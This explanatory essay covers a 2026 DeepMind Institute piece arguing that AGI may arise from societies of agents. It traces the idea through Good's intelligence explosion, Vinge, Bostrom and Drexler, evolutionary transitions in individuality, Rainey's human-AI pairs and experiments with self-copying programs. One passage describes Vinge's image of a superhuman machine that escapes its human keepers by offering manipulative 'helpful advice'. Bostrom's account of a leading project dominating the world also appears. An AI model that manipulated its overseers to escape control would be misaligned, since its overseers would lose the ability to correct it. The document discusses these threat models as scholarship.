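# The DeepMind Institute's essay "Artificial symbiotic intelligence" and the idea of a social intelligence explosion

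## The essay and the debate it entered, 1965 to 2021

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, by Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, is an essay about the form that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, might take. The DeepMind Institute, a forum started by researchers from Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published it on 24 September 2026 with the subtitle "Agents, AGI and the orchestration of many minds". The three writers argue that AGI may come from societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model can, and may not be a single general-purpose mind. In support, they compare AI with the history of life, whose major transitions, from many-celled bodies to human culture, were highly social. They expect the next "intelligence explosion" to be social too. On this view, the practical task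 is to learn how to organise, govern and live within networks of agents and people.

All three authors work at Google. Bratton is a visiting researcher with its Paradigms of Intelligence team and also holds a post at the University of California, San Diego. Agüera y Arcas founded that team. He is a Google vice president and the chief technology officer of its Technology & Society group, according to the author note on *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, an earlier article he and Manyika wrote for the magazine Noema. Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, and one of the three directors of the institute that published the essay.

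The institute had opened eight days earlier, on 16 September 2026, with three directors: Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the institute's managing editor; Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chair; and Manyika (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Its first essays dealt with economic policy, the reading of models' written reasoning, global access to AI and human flourishing. The directors wrote that contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds (quoted in Curi 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). On its front page, the institute describes its pieces as conversation starters and tells readers not to take them as Google's official view. The essay therefore gives the opinion of three well-placed people at Google, which has not adopted it as its own.

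### Models, agents and scaffolds

A software job shows how the parts of such a society work together. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers change their delivery address after they have paid. A planning agent reads the request and the shop's existing program, then splits the job into adding a button, checking that the parcel has not left the warehouse, and creating a new label. A coding agent writes these changes into a copy of the program. A testing agent runs the copy and tries difficult cases, such as a parcel that leaves while the customer is still typing. That case fails, so the coding agent receives the error report and tries again. Once the tests pass, a human programmer reads the changes and decides whether they go live.

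A *model* is a trained AI network that turns an input into an output; a large language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a system built on one or more models that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and memory. The *scaffold*, which engineers also call a harness, is the software around the models. In the shop, it assigns each agent its part of the work, stores the record of failed attempts, lets the coding agent change the copy but not the live program, and blocks the release until the programmer approves it. *Orchestration* means dividing the job among agents and people and combining what they produce. The science writer Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

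The planner, the coder and the tester in a society of agents may all be copies of one model with different instructions. Whether AGI will be one system or many therefore depends partly on whether we count models or agents.

The essay gives the scaffold a large role. In a passage that the consultant Neely (2026) quotes in *Agent networks*, it locates the collective intelligence of such networks in the "embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". A test result from the same month shows how much the scaffold can affect performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment without written instructions and work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's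 reasoning state from one request to the next. Both runs used the same model, so the result is not evidence that a team outperforms an individual, but it does mean that a score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

The word "agent" also covers a wide range of systems. In an August 2026 article in Nature, a Google DeepMind team reviewed seven definitions and found the same elements recurring: perceiving an environment, pursuing goals, acting, and needing no step-by-step control from outside. A program that places stones on a simulated board and one that makes payments and operates a computer can both satisfy such a definition, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026). The team therefore proposed grading agents on autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals and generality instead of using a yes-or-no label.

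"AGI" is an even looser term. The institute's launch essay sets a stricter standard than the definition given above, requiring a system to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to the essay, current systems still failed at some basic tasks. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had declared it achieved after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had said much the same. AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test. Both the essay's definition and the earlier one describe what a system can do without specifying how many parts it has.

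### The intelligence explosion, from Good to Vinge

The single general-purpose mind that the essay's authors argue against has a long history. Two of them had described it more sharply six months earlier in an article for the journal Science. There Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, wrote of "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". The bootstrapping comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument is short:

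1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, so he did not mean the argument as a warning.

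The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. A machine that out-designs every human engineer can presumably improve on human work, but its successors may not keep improving at the same rate. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. After fifty rounds, the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if improvements get harder to find and each round brings half the gain of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines keep improving for ever without becoming more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises don't establish whether the gains would hold steady or shrink, or how long each round would take. If every new design needs a new factory, even steady gains of 10 per cent could take centuries to produce a large improvement.

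Evans and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that intelligence is high-dimensional and relational, so there is no single quantity that could undergo runaway growth. This weakens the calculations just given, which treat capability as one number. It weakens Good's argument less, because his loop requires growth only in the ability to design better designers.

The four steps don't require a single machine, either. Good's definition is a standard of performance, so a group of cooperating programs that together out-designed every human engineer would meet it, and the loop would run the same way as with one giant program. How fast the loop runs is a separate matter. A lone machine might improve slowly because each advance is harder than the last, while a population of agents might improve very fast because any advance one agent makes can be copied to the rest within minutes.

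The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the argument its best-known later form at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Good's passage and added an argument about speed. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" scenarios in their heads. Machines that ran such scenarios faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals, and they would build their successors on ever shorter time scales. Vinge called the result a singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop being useful. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

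Vinge was less hopeful than Good about controlling a superhuman machine. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Sooner or later, the prisoner would offer them some "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge called a human-like mind run at high speed "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, just as a human mind differs from a dog's, which might still never arrive at a human insight if it ran very fast for a thousand years.

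Vinge also described how this might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If so, computers could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge thought hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, a step that Good's loop depends on.

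Evans and colleagues cite Vinge for the word "singularity". His 1993 paper listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one relied on computers becoming intelligent by themselves. In the others, the human brain would be improved biologically, people and computers would become so closely linked that the user counts as superhuman, or large networks would "wake up" together with their users. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably easier than building pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. He appealed to the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that mutual aid between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He also expected a network to awaken suddenly, so his paper describes an intelligence explosion that is both plural and fast.

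### Intelligence as a collective

Vinge remarked in passing that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", a phrase he took from a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky was writing about the ordinary human mind. He proposed that it consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that each one "can only do some simple thing that needs no mind", in a passage that Ananthaswamy quotes. His example was a child building a tower of blocks. From outside, a process named Builder seems to know how to build towers, but it only switches on other processes that begin the tower, add a block and end. The process that adds a block, named Add, in turn switches on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to processes that merely see or grasp.

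Minsky insisted on stupid parts for a philosophical reason: if you explain a mind by pointing to smaller minds inside it, you still have to explain the smaller minds. The agents in the online shop are very different from his parts, because each runs on a model that can already hold a conversation and write a program. Ananthaswamy is careful not to equate the two. Even if Minsky was right about the brain, it would not follow that a thousand language models are cleverer together than one is alone. Minsky's book supports the weaker claim that something which looks like one mind from outside can be made up of many separate parts.

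In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intelligence surpassing ours might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, he estimated, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence joins a large number of lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Speed and quality correspond fairly closely to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. Bostrom added the collective as a form in its own right, and treated companies and scientific communities as weaker versions that already exist.

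Bostrom thought collective superintelligence does best on problems that split into parts many workers can solve in parallel, such as designing an airliner. Some problems may not split this way, and a single better mind could solve them where many lesser minds fail. The strength of a society of agents therefore depends partly on the work it has to do, not only on its size. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, the first form to arrive could later be replaced by another.

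For speed he had a separate account, which he wrote as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Growth can become explosive once the system supplies most of the effort, provided that recalcitrance does not climb as quickly. In the earlier example of halving gains, recalcitrance does climb. The ratio does not include the number of minds. Bostrom did see a practical link between speed and the number of projects. If the whole rise in intelligence takes a few days, a rival project six months behind has no chance to catch up, and the leader may end up in a position to dominate the world. If it takes decades, many projects can stay level. But the number of projects does not determine the number of minds,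 because a single dominant project could run a million agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest account of fast progress without a central mind. (Vinge had criticised his earlier idea, in 1993, that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results.) In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler described "comprehensive AI services", a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating, designing chips or proving theorems, with bounded time and resources. The collection becomes comprehensive when it includes a service that develops new services. Together, the services can then take on any task that a general intelligence could.

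Drexler kept Good's loop but located it in the process of AI research, which consists of many separate jobs, such as preparing data, proposing designs, running tests and comparing results. As developers automate these jobs one after another, they can use each improved tool to build better ones. Progress can then become very rapid without any program rewriting itself or any machine having particular goals. On safety, Drexler concluded that a planner need not have long-term goals of its own if it hands its plans to people and to other services that check them. In this he differs from Bostrom, much of whose book concerns a superintelligent agent that pursues a goal by every available means.

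The obvious doubt about Drexler's picture is that a customer who wants the delivery problem solved would rather hand the whole job to one system than buy twelve services and connect them. Drexler accepted that people could build broad agents out of services, but argued that they would not need to. By 2026 they were building them anyway. The systems in the Nature article that make payments and operate computers are more fully agents than his account required. The society that Bratton and colleagues describe has many parts, as Drexler's does, but its members pursue tasks over many steps, so his safety argument does not automatically apply to it.

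The last of these accounts is more a criticism of how AI is funded than a forecast. *How AI Fails Us* was published in December 2021 by Divya Siddarth and six co-authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist James Evans. They argued that the AI industry is mistaken to pursue autonomous systems that outperform people at one task after another, because intelligence is social and relational. They also argued that measuring progress by how well a machine copies a person rewards replacing people over assisting them, and concentrates power among those who build the machines. They wanted funders to support a range of approaches that help people work together, and cited Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as examples.

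Drexler's services could in principle run with very few people involved, whereas human involvement is central to what Siddarth and her co-authors propose. That gives their paper a political content that Minsky, Bostrom and Drexler mostly lack, but it also limits what the paper can establish. One can agree that centralised, autonomous AI is a bad goal and still expect somebody to build it. Tools meant to help people may also come to replace them. A coding tool that assists a programmer one year may do the job alone the next, without anyone having changed the goal.

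Evans links this paper to the circle around the essay, as he was the lead author of the Science article with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. Evans and colleagues wrote there that a "monolithic singularity" framework leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. Plurality alone does not support that conclusion. Rules written only for a single mind will miss their target if that mind never arrives. But concerns about pace are about Good's loop, and rules that slow it would affect a society of agents as well as a single machine, because the loop runs as easily through either.

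## 1967 to 2023: How biology explains the merging of individuals into larger ones

Bratton and colleagues take their comparison between AI and the history of life from a branch of evolutionary theory that studies the few occasions when organisms that had lived and reproduced separately became parts of a larger one. Several such mergers led to the human body. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe settled inside another, and cells whose ancestors lived alone became tissue. Since the 1960s, biologists have worked out in some detail what a group needs to become an individual. A partnership between people and AI has to meet the same conditions for the comparison to be more than a figure of speech.

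### The captured bacterium

Lynn Margulis, the biologist Vinge appealed to, published *On the Origin of Mitosing Cells* in 1967 under the name Lynn Sagan. In it she argued that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. Mitochondria are the small bodies inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi that use oxygen to release energy from food. She proposed that a larger cell took in an oxygen-using bacterium without digesting it. The host supplied food and shelter in return for energy from the bacterium, and the two divided together for so many generations that they became one organism. She explained chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants, in the same way. Her third proposal, that the whip-like tails of some cells were also once bacteria, has not held up. Biologists use the word *symbiogenesis* for the lasting merger of different organisms into a new kind of organism, and researchers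 have since borrowed it for computer programs that copy themselves.

Mitochondria have their own DNA and multiply by splitting, as bacteria do. When researchers compared gene sequences in the following decades, they found that those of mitochondria belong among the bacteria. How the merger happened is less clear. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, the biologist Szathmáry (2015) thought it was even less clear than it had been twenty years before. Some biologists hold that the host could already engulf its prey, and that a bacterium it engulfed survived inside it. Others hold that a cell needed the energy of mitochondria before it could become complex enough to engulf anything.

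The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands, while human mitochondria have 37. Some of the lost genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and others disappeared once the host performed their functions. A mitochondrion can no longer live or reproduce outside a cell, and none is known to have regained that ability. The host's dependence has proved easier to undo. Some parasites of humans have lost their mitochondria altogether and survived, as West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*.

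### Eight transitions, then seven

John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, and Szathmáry listed this merger as one of a series of transitions in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They argued that some lineages had become more complex over 3.5 billion years because of a small number of changes in how organisms store and pass on information. Szathmáry revised the list in 2015.

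| 1995 | 2015 |
|---|---|
| Copying molecules gather in compartments | First cells, including chromosomes |
| Separate genes link into chromosomes | (part of the first cells) |
| RNA hands its two jobs to DNA and proteins | Genetic code |
| Simple cells give rise to cells with a nucleus | Cells with a nucleus, including sex |
| Asexual reproduction gives way to sex | (part of cells with a nucleus) |
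| (not listed) | Chloroplasts and their relatives |
| Single cells give rise to animals, plants and fungi | The same |
| Solitary animals give rise to colonies with sterile workers | The same |
| Primate groups give rise to human societies with language | The same |

After many of the transitions, units that used to copy themselves independently can do so only as parts of a whole. The parts often divide the labour, and together they achieve what the same number of isolated individuals could not. A new way of passing on information also tends to appear. It can usually transmit only a few messages at first and later becomes practically unlimited, as language did. Szathmáry adds that nobody ever claimed every transition has all of these features.

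Chromosomes show how a merger can settle a conflict. Suppose an early cell needs three different genes and carries two loose copies of each. When it splits, each copy goes at random to one daughter or the other, so a given daughter has only about a 42 per cent chance of getting all three genes (¾ × ¾ × ¾). If the three genes sit on one chromosome and the cell has two copies of it, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Linked genes also cannot outcopy one another inside the cell, because they are copied together. Since linking genes improves a cell that already exists, Szathmáry moved chromosomes into the entry on first cells. He demoted sex because a mating pair does not become part of something larger or produce further mating pairs as its offspring.

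The biologist David Queller, reviewing the 1995 book, described it as two books in one, the first about inheritance and the second about cooperation. He also divided the transitions into two types, which Szathmáry adopted. In a *fraternal* transition, like joins like. The cells of an animal body, for example, all descend from one fertilised egg. Their ancestors first benefited from size alone, and only later specialised into types such as muscle and nerve. In an *egalitarian* transition, unlike partners join, and each brings something the other lacks from the start, as the host and the bacterium did. Kinship is the main check on conflict in the fraternal type. In the egalitarian type, each partner needs a fair share of reproduction, because neither can reproduce on the other's behalf. In a lichen, which is a partnership of fungus and alga, the fungal cells cannot produce an alga.

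A person and an AI system would be an egalitarian pair. A team of agents running on copies of one model looks more like the fraternal type, at least on the surface.

### When a group becomes an individual

West and colleagues narrowed the theory to the second of Queller's two books. They left out the genetic code, sex and language, and kept only the transitions that produce a new individual. They required two things of such a transition. First, the units must be mutually dependent, so that those that could once replicate independently can now do so only within the larger unit. Second, conflict within the group must be so slight that a biologist can treat the whole as one organism pursuing its own reproduction.

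Several animals and microbes meet only one of the two conditions, or neither. Social aphids have hardly any conflict, but a mother can still breed without her soldiers. Melipona bees depend on one another, yet 5 to 14 per cent of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. Some slime moulds meet neither condition. Their cells live alone until the environment turns harsh, then gather into a stalk that scatters spores, and cheats can join without doing their share.

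To get as far as a transition, a group first has to cooperate at all, and the basic account of how help evolves is Hamilton's rule, after the British biologist William Hamilton. Help spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the one who receives help, and r is their relatedness, a measure of how far they share genes through common descent. Let the benefit be 3 and the cost 2. Between clones r is 1, so rb is 3, which exceeds 2, and help spreads. Between half-siblings r is 0.25, so rb is 0.75, and help dies out. At these prices the dividing line is a relatedness of two thirds.

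The rule explains why individuals help each other, but a transition also requires the interests of a helper and its group to align. To work out when they would, West and colleagues compare the helper's relatedness to the young it could help raise with its relatedness to its own offspring. Suppose a young insect can either leave and raise two offspring or stay and help its mother raise three extra ones. If the mother mates with one male for life, the three are full siblings, related to the helper by a half, just as its own offspring would be. Staying is worth 3 × ½, or 1.5, and leaving is worth 2 × ½, or 1, so selection favours staying, which is also best for the colony. If the mother has a new mate each time, the three are half-siblings, and staying is worth only 3 × ¼, or 0.75. Selection then favours leaving, even though this is worse for the colony.

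A larger benefit can change this decision without removing the conflict. With half-siblings, the helper should stay only if its help yields more than four extra young, but the colony gains from anything above two, so their interests diverge between two and four. West and colleagues therefore conclude that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot by itself make up for low relatedness. The evolutionary record supports this. Permanent many-celled life has arisen only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, so that the whole group is a clone. Colonies with permanently sterile workers have arisen only where offspring stay to help parents who are asexual or mate for life. Policing can help afterwards, as when honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers lay, but West and colleagues think it has seldom started a transition.

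Whether selection favours division of labour depends on how output grows with effort. Suppose doubling the effort on a task quadruples the output. Two cells that each split their time equally between feeding and swimming then produce a quarter of a unit of each, or half a unit of each between them. If one cell only feeds and the other only swims, together they produce a whole unit of each. If instead each extra hour adds less than the last, two generalists do better, and selection should leave them as they are. Where specialising raises output enough, the parts may lose the ability to do anything else, and this seems to be the usual way they come to depend on each other. The parts also need signals to coordinate their work, and selection keeps those signals honest most easily when sender and receiver have the same interests.

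The arithmetic about kin does not apply directly between species, since a host and its guest share no recent ancestor. Two other mechanisms can take the place of kinship. If the guest passes only from parent to offspring, it can multiply only by helping its host to multiply. Otherwise, the host can reward good partners and punish bad ones. Legumes feed the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and certain squid expel bacteria that fail to glow. West and colleagues doubt that punishment alone suppresses enough conflict for a full transition. They also say there is little theory about partners of different species, which matters here because the human-AI case is of that type.

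### Transitions in the laboratory

Researchers have reproduced parts of the process in test tubes. William Ratcliff and colleagues, in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), began with ten populations of single-celled yeast. Each day they let the cells sink in a tube and moved only those near the bottom to fresh food. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured mutants whose cells stayed together. Within sixty days, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations.

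The clusters form because daughter cells fail to detach from their mothers, which makes each cluster a clone. They reproduce when branches break off and grow into new snowflakes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that genes that control the death of single cells have come to play a part in how the branches break. So a simple life cycle and cooperation between clones can both arise very quickly. The cells had not become fully dependent on each other, since a yeast cell that comes loose can still divide and start a new cluster.

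Paul Rainey, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has worked on a puzzle that the yeast only partly answers. For selection to act on groups, groups must already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. One cannot explain how groups came to reproduce by saying that selection favoured the groups that reproduced. His solution is that the surroundings can do the job at first. In his example, microbes in a pond can reach oxygen only by growing in mats around scattered reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. When one mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another colonise the empty reed, and that amounts to a mat having offspring. Rainey calls this *ecological scaffolding*. (It has nothing to do with the software scaffold around a set of agents, though the two turn out to have something in common.)

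His group tried the idea on partners of different types. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in colour, one glowing red and the other green, so that an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They then started two new wells from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells. In a control run, they chose the 30 survivors at random. After 35 rounds, green had taken over every control well, because green cells grow slightly faster. Both colours remained in the selected wells, because selection among groups had overcome selection among cells.

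However, the experimenters had to keep sorting the wells. Rainey expects that with more time some mutation would tie the two strains together, perhaps by making red cells stick to green ones, and the mixture would then hold without sorting. In mathematical models, interactions that correct the ratio evolve and persist after the outside selection stops. The 35 rounds demonstrated the earlier stage, in which someone outside the group imposes its reproduction.

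### Whether the transitions are one kind of thing

A theory of transitions is useful for forecasting only if past transitions have something in common. In *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, McShea and Simpson (2011) doubted that they do. They open with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower stood for the age of the world and the paint on its topmost knob for the human part, anybody would see that the tower was built for the paint. They worry that authors can apply the label "transition" to any event they consider important, and people tend to consider the arrival of humans very important.

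The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell similarly argued that the transitions are not a natural kind, meaning a group united by some deep shared property. They added that the list omits very important events, such as the filling of the atmosphere with oxygen, which changed the conditions of life for almost everything that came after but did not join any organisms into a new one. The biologist Matthew Herron reviewed their criticisms in a series of blog posts and agreed with most of them in *Time for a revision?* He would keep a single criterion, the appearance of a new individual. In a later paper, he proposes removing the genetic code and human language from the list and adding neglected cases that meet the criterion.

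Szathmáry defends the double standard as a feature of the theory, saying it would be surprising if one dimension captured all the great achievements of evolution. He may be right about biology, but the double standard makes an argument by analogy risky. Cells with mitochondria are on the list because separate organisms merged, while human societies are there largely because language is a new way to pass on information. If AI is also a new way to pass on information, it might belong on the list too, but that would not imply anything about whether people and machines will merge.

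### Whether human culture is a transition

Human society is the most disputed entry and the one that matters most to an argument about AI. Szathmáry thinks human groups are too short-lived and too loosely bounded to count if the comparison is with a termite mound, but that they do count in another sense. Language lets people negotiate who does what, which no other animal can do, and it lets skills accumulate over generations. Groups with useful customs flourish, and others copy them. Grandmothers, who no longer bear children but help to raise them, are a mild version of the worker caste. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) goes further and describes human evolution as a full transition, on the ground that our ancestors suppressed competition within groups until selection between groups became the main force.

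In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) asks whether the process is still going on. He looks for growth in size, specialisation and inseparability, and identifies six steps: foraging bands, the first towns, city-states, kingdoms, empires and, more tentatively, a single global network. The growth in size and specialisation is hard to deny. Most people today, for example, could not make their own medicines or grow their own food.

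West and colleagues nevertheless judge that humans fall short on both of their conditions. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, makes the fullest case against such a transition. Human groups overlap. One person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, so it is unclear which group selection could act on. Societies spread and endure more often than they reproduce, which leaves few rivals to select among. People change jobs, while a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. Organisms that become parts of a larger individual also lose some of their own internal structures. A skin cell has fewer than a free-living single-celled organism, because the body feeds it and moves it about. McShea calls this a *complexity drain* and finds little sign of it in people, who can still survive alone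 in the wild. He admits that much of this is impression, and that settling it would require counting the connections and the parts.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks the second of these reasons is decisive. A society's members can come to depend on each other without the society producing daughter societies that inherit its traits and compete. That seems right, and it also explains why the two sides disagree about the same history. Carmel is tracking integration, which has certainly increased, while the theory of individuality is about reproduction, and the evidence that human groups reproduce in this sense is poor. Rainey reaches the same conclusion. He can think of only one change that would turn human groups into units like beehives, which is a breeding caste with everyone else as its sterile helpers, and he considers it infinitely remote and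 "truly horrific".

### People and AI, condition by condition

Rainey finds a merger with machines much more plausible. People already reproduce, and although AI systems do not, someone can copy their contents. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and required parents to copy what their devices had learned onto each child's device. Children would then inherit a version of their parents' AI along with their parents' genes. The pairs of person and device would vary, some would leave more offspring than others, and the offspring would resemble their parents, which is all that natural selection needs. Rainey calls transitions of this sort "imminently realizable" and notes that parents already hand down phones with the apps still on them.

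The unit that reproduces here is a person together with a device, and the legal rule plays the same role as the reeds in the pond. Selection would favour the pairs that leave the most surviving children, which need not be the most intelligent, despite talk of an intelligence explosion. An assistant that helped its owners find a spouse and reminded them about vaccinations would spread even if it made them no cleverer, while one that made them brilliant but childless would disappear with them. A new individual in the evolutionary sense also need not be a new mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats the formation of a new mind as a separate question, which calls for further kinds of organisation.

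Selection would also take time. The red and green bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, and the mixture still needed an experimenter. Thirty-five human generations take about nine hundred years. A parliament could put Rainey's rule into force next year, so "imminently" is a fair description of the set-up, but not of the changes that selection would produce. Rainey's partial answer is that AI, unlike a hammer, learns and responds in real time, so people and devices could come to depend on each other much faster than genes change. They surely could, but this dependence would begin as a habit, and people's children might not take it up.

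Cooperation and division of labour are the easy conditions to meet. The partners start with different strengths, as in any egalitarian transition, and each can gain from what the other does. Legumes and their root bacteria also meet these conditions, but West and colleagues do not count them as a transition, because the plants can grow without the bacteria and the bacteria can cheat.

Present-day AI fits the biological account worst on the question of conflict. A few companies each train a model, offer the same one to millions of people and replace it within months. A child who starts using AI gets the current model, not what the parents' system had learned. In biological terms, the symbiont comes from the environment, and West and colleagues expect the most conflict when that happens. A model spreads because it earns money for its developer or performs well on the developer's tests, whether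 or not its users have children. Users can cancel their subscription to a bad assistant, much as the squid expels bacteria that don't glow. This may keep the service decent without merging the user and the AI into one organism. Rainey also worries that a state or a religious movement could alter what passes from parent to child to serve its own ends.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2025) has since distinguished AI that copies itself and forms partnerships with people from central AI that shapes people without reproducing alongside them. The paper also addresses the assumption, in the conditions of West and colleagues, that both partners were independent organisms before the merger, as the ancestor of the mitochondrion was. AI never lived independently, because people made it, so Rainey proposes a class of transitions that begin with something a lineage generates from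 within. His other main example is transmissible cancer, according to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). Such a cancer starts as part of one animal's body and becomes a lineage that passes from animal to animal, which shows that something a lineage generates need not keep serving it.

Teams made up only of AI agents fit the theory better than human societies do in one respect, because an operator can copy a whole team, including its models, division of roles, rules and stored memory. If a company runs fifty versions of a team, keeps the best ten and makes altered copies of those, the teams reproduce, vary and pass on their traits, which is what Nejad Kourki finds missing in human groups. Like Rainey's experimenters with their wells, the company is selecting artificially, and its selection favours whatever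 it measures. This copying doesn't ensure that conflict inside a team is low. Copies of one model are alike in the way clones are, but Hamilton's rule predicts harmony among clones because helping a clone spreads the helper's own genes. An agent that helps another gains nothing similar unless the operator arranges it. The people who work with the team are also not copied with it.

In Rainey's scheme, the device depends completely on its owner from the start for power, upkeep and copying. The owner does not depend on the device at first, but Rainey expects continued selection on the pair to bring that about quickly. If biology is a guide, this loss of independence would be hard to notice as it happened, because each partner gives up only what the other already does well. The mitochondrion lost genes in the same way. Some moved into the nucleus and others disappeared, and the partner that kept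 the nucleus was the one that could later do without the other. For people and AI, much would depend on who keeps the skills and records that both need. A family that has let a device take over its accounts, medical history and navigation is partly in the mitochondrion's position, because the device now holds some of what the family needs.

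## 2024 to 2025: Self-copying programs and the claim that intelligence grows by merger

Rainey's pairs of person and device begin with people, who already reproduce. Agüera y Arcas has studied an earlier step, how self-copying begins where nothing yet copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) reported that short random programs that run on one another without any goal often turn into programs that copy themselves. Seven of the eight authors worked at Google, and the eighth was the sociologist James Evans, later the lead author of the Science article on the next intelligence explosion. The experiment became the starting point for Agüera y Arcas's wider account, in which life and intelligence grow mainly by merger.

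### How random programs came to copy themselves

The main experiment uses a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 bytes. A byte can take 256 values, and at the start the computer fills every string with random ones. Only ten of the values count as instructions, in a language that the team adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language of 1993. A fresh string therefore has two or three instructions on average, among dozens of bytes that do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and treats every pair in the same way:

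1. It joins the two programs end to end into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It reads along the string from the first byte and carries out any instruction it meets. An instruction can move one of two pointers, called heads, a step left or right. It can raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop.
3. It stops at the end of the string, at a loop marker that has no partner, or after reading 8,192 characters.
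4. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes the run has made.

Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can rewrite both itself and its partner. Nobody gives the programs a task or scores them. In the standard runs, the computer also changes bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024 per cent, to imitate mutation.

At first the pairings change very little, but in many soups they eventually produce a program that copies itself over the programs it is paired with. The team found that one of these copiers uses a short loop. The loop moves one head back from the first byte, which wraps it around to the far end of the partner. It copies the first byte there, moves the other head forward one place, and repeats. After 64 repeats it has written the whole program over the partner in reverse. Because this program is the same in both directions,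 the result is a working copy.

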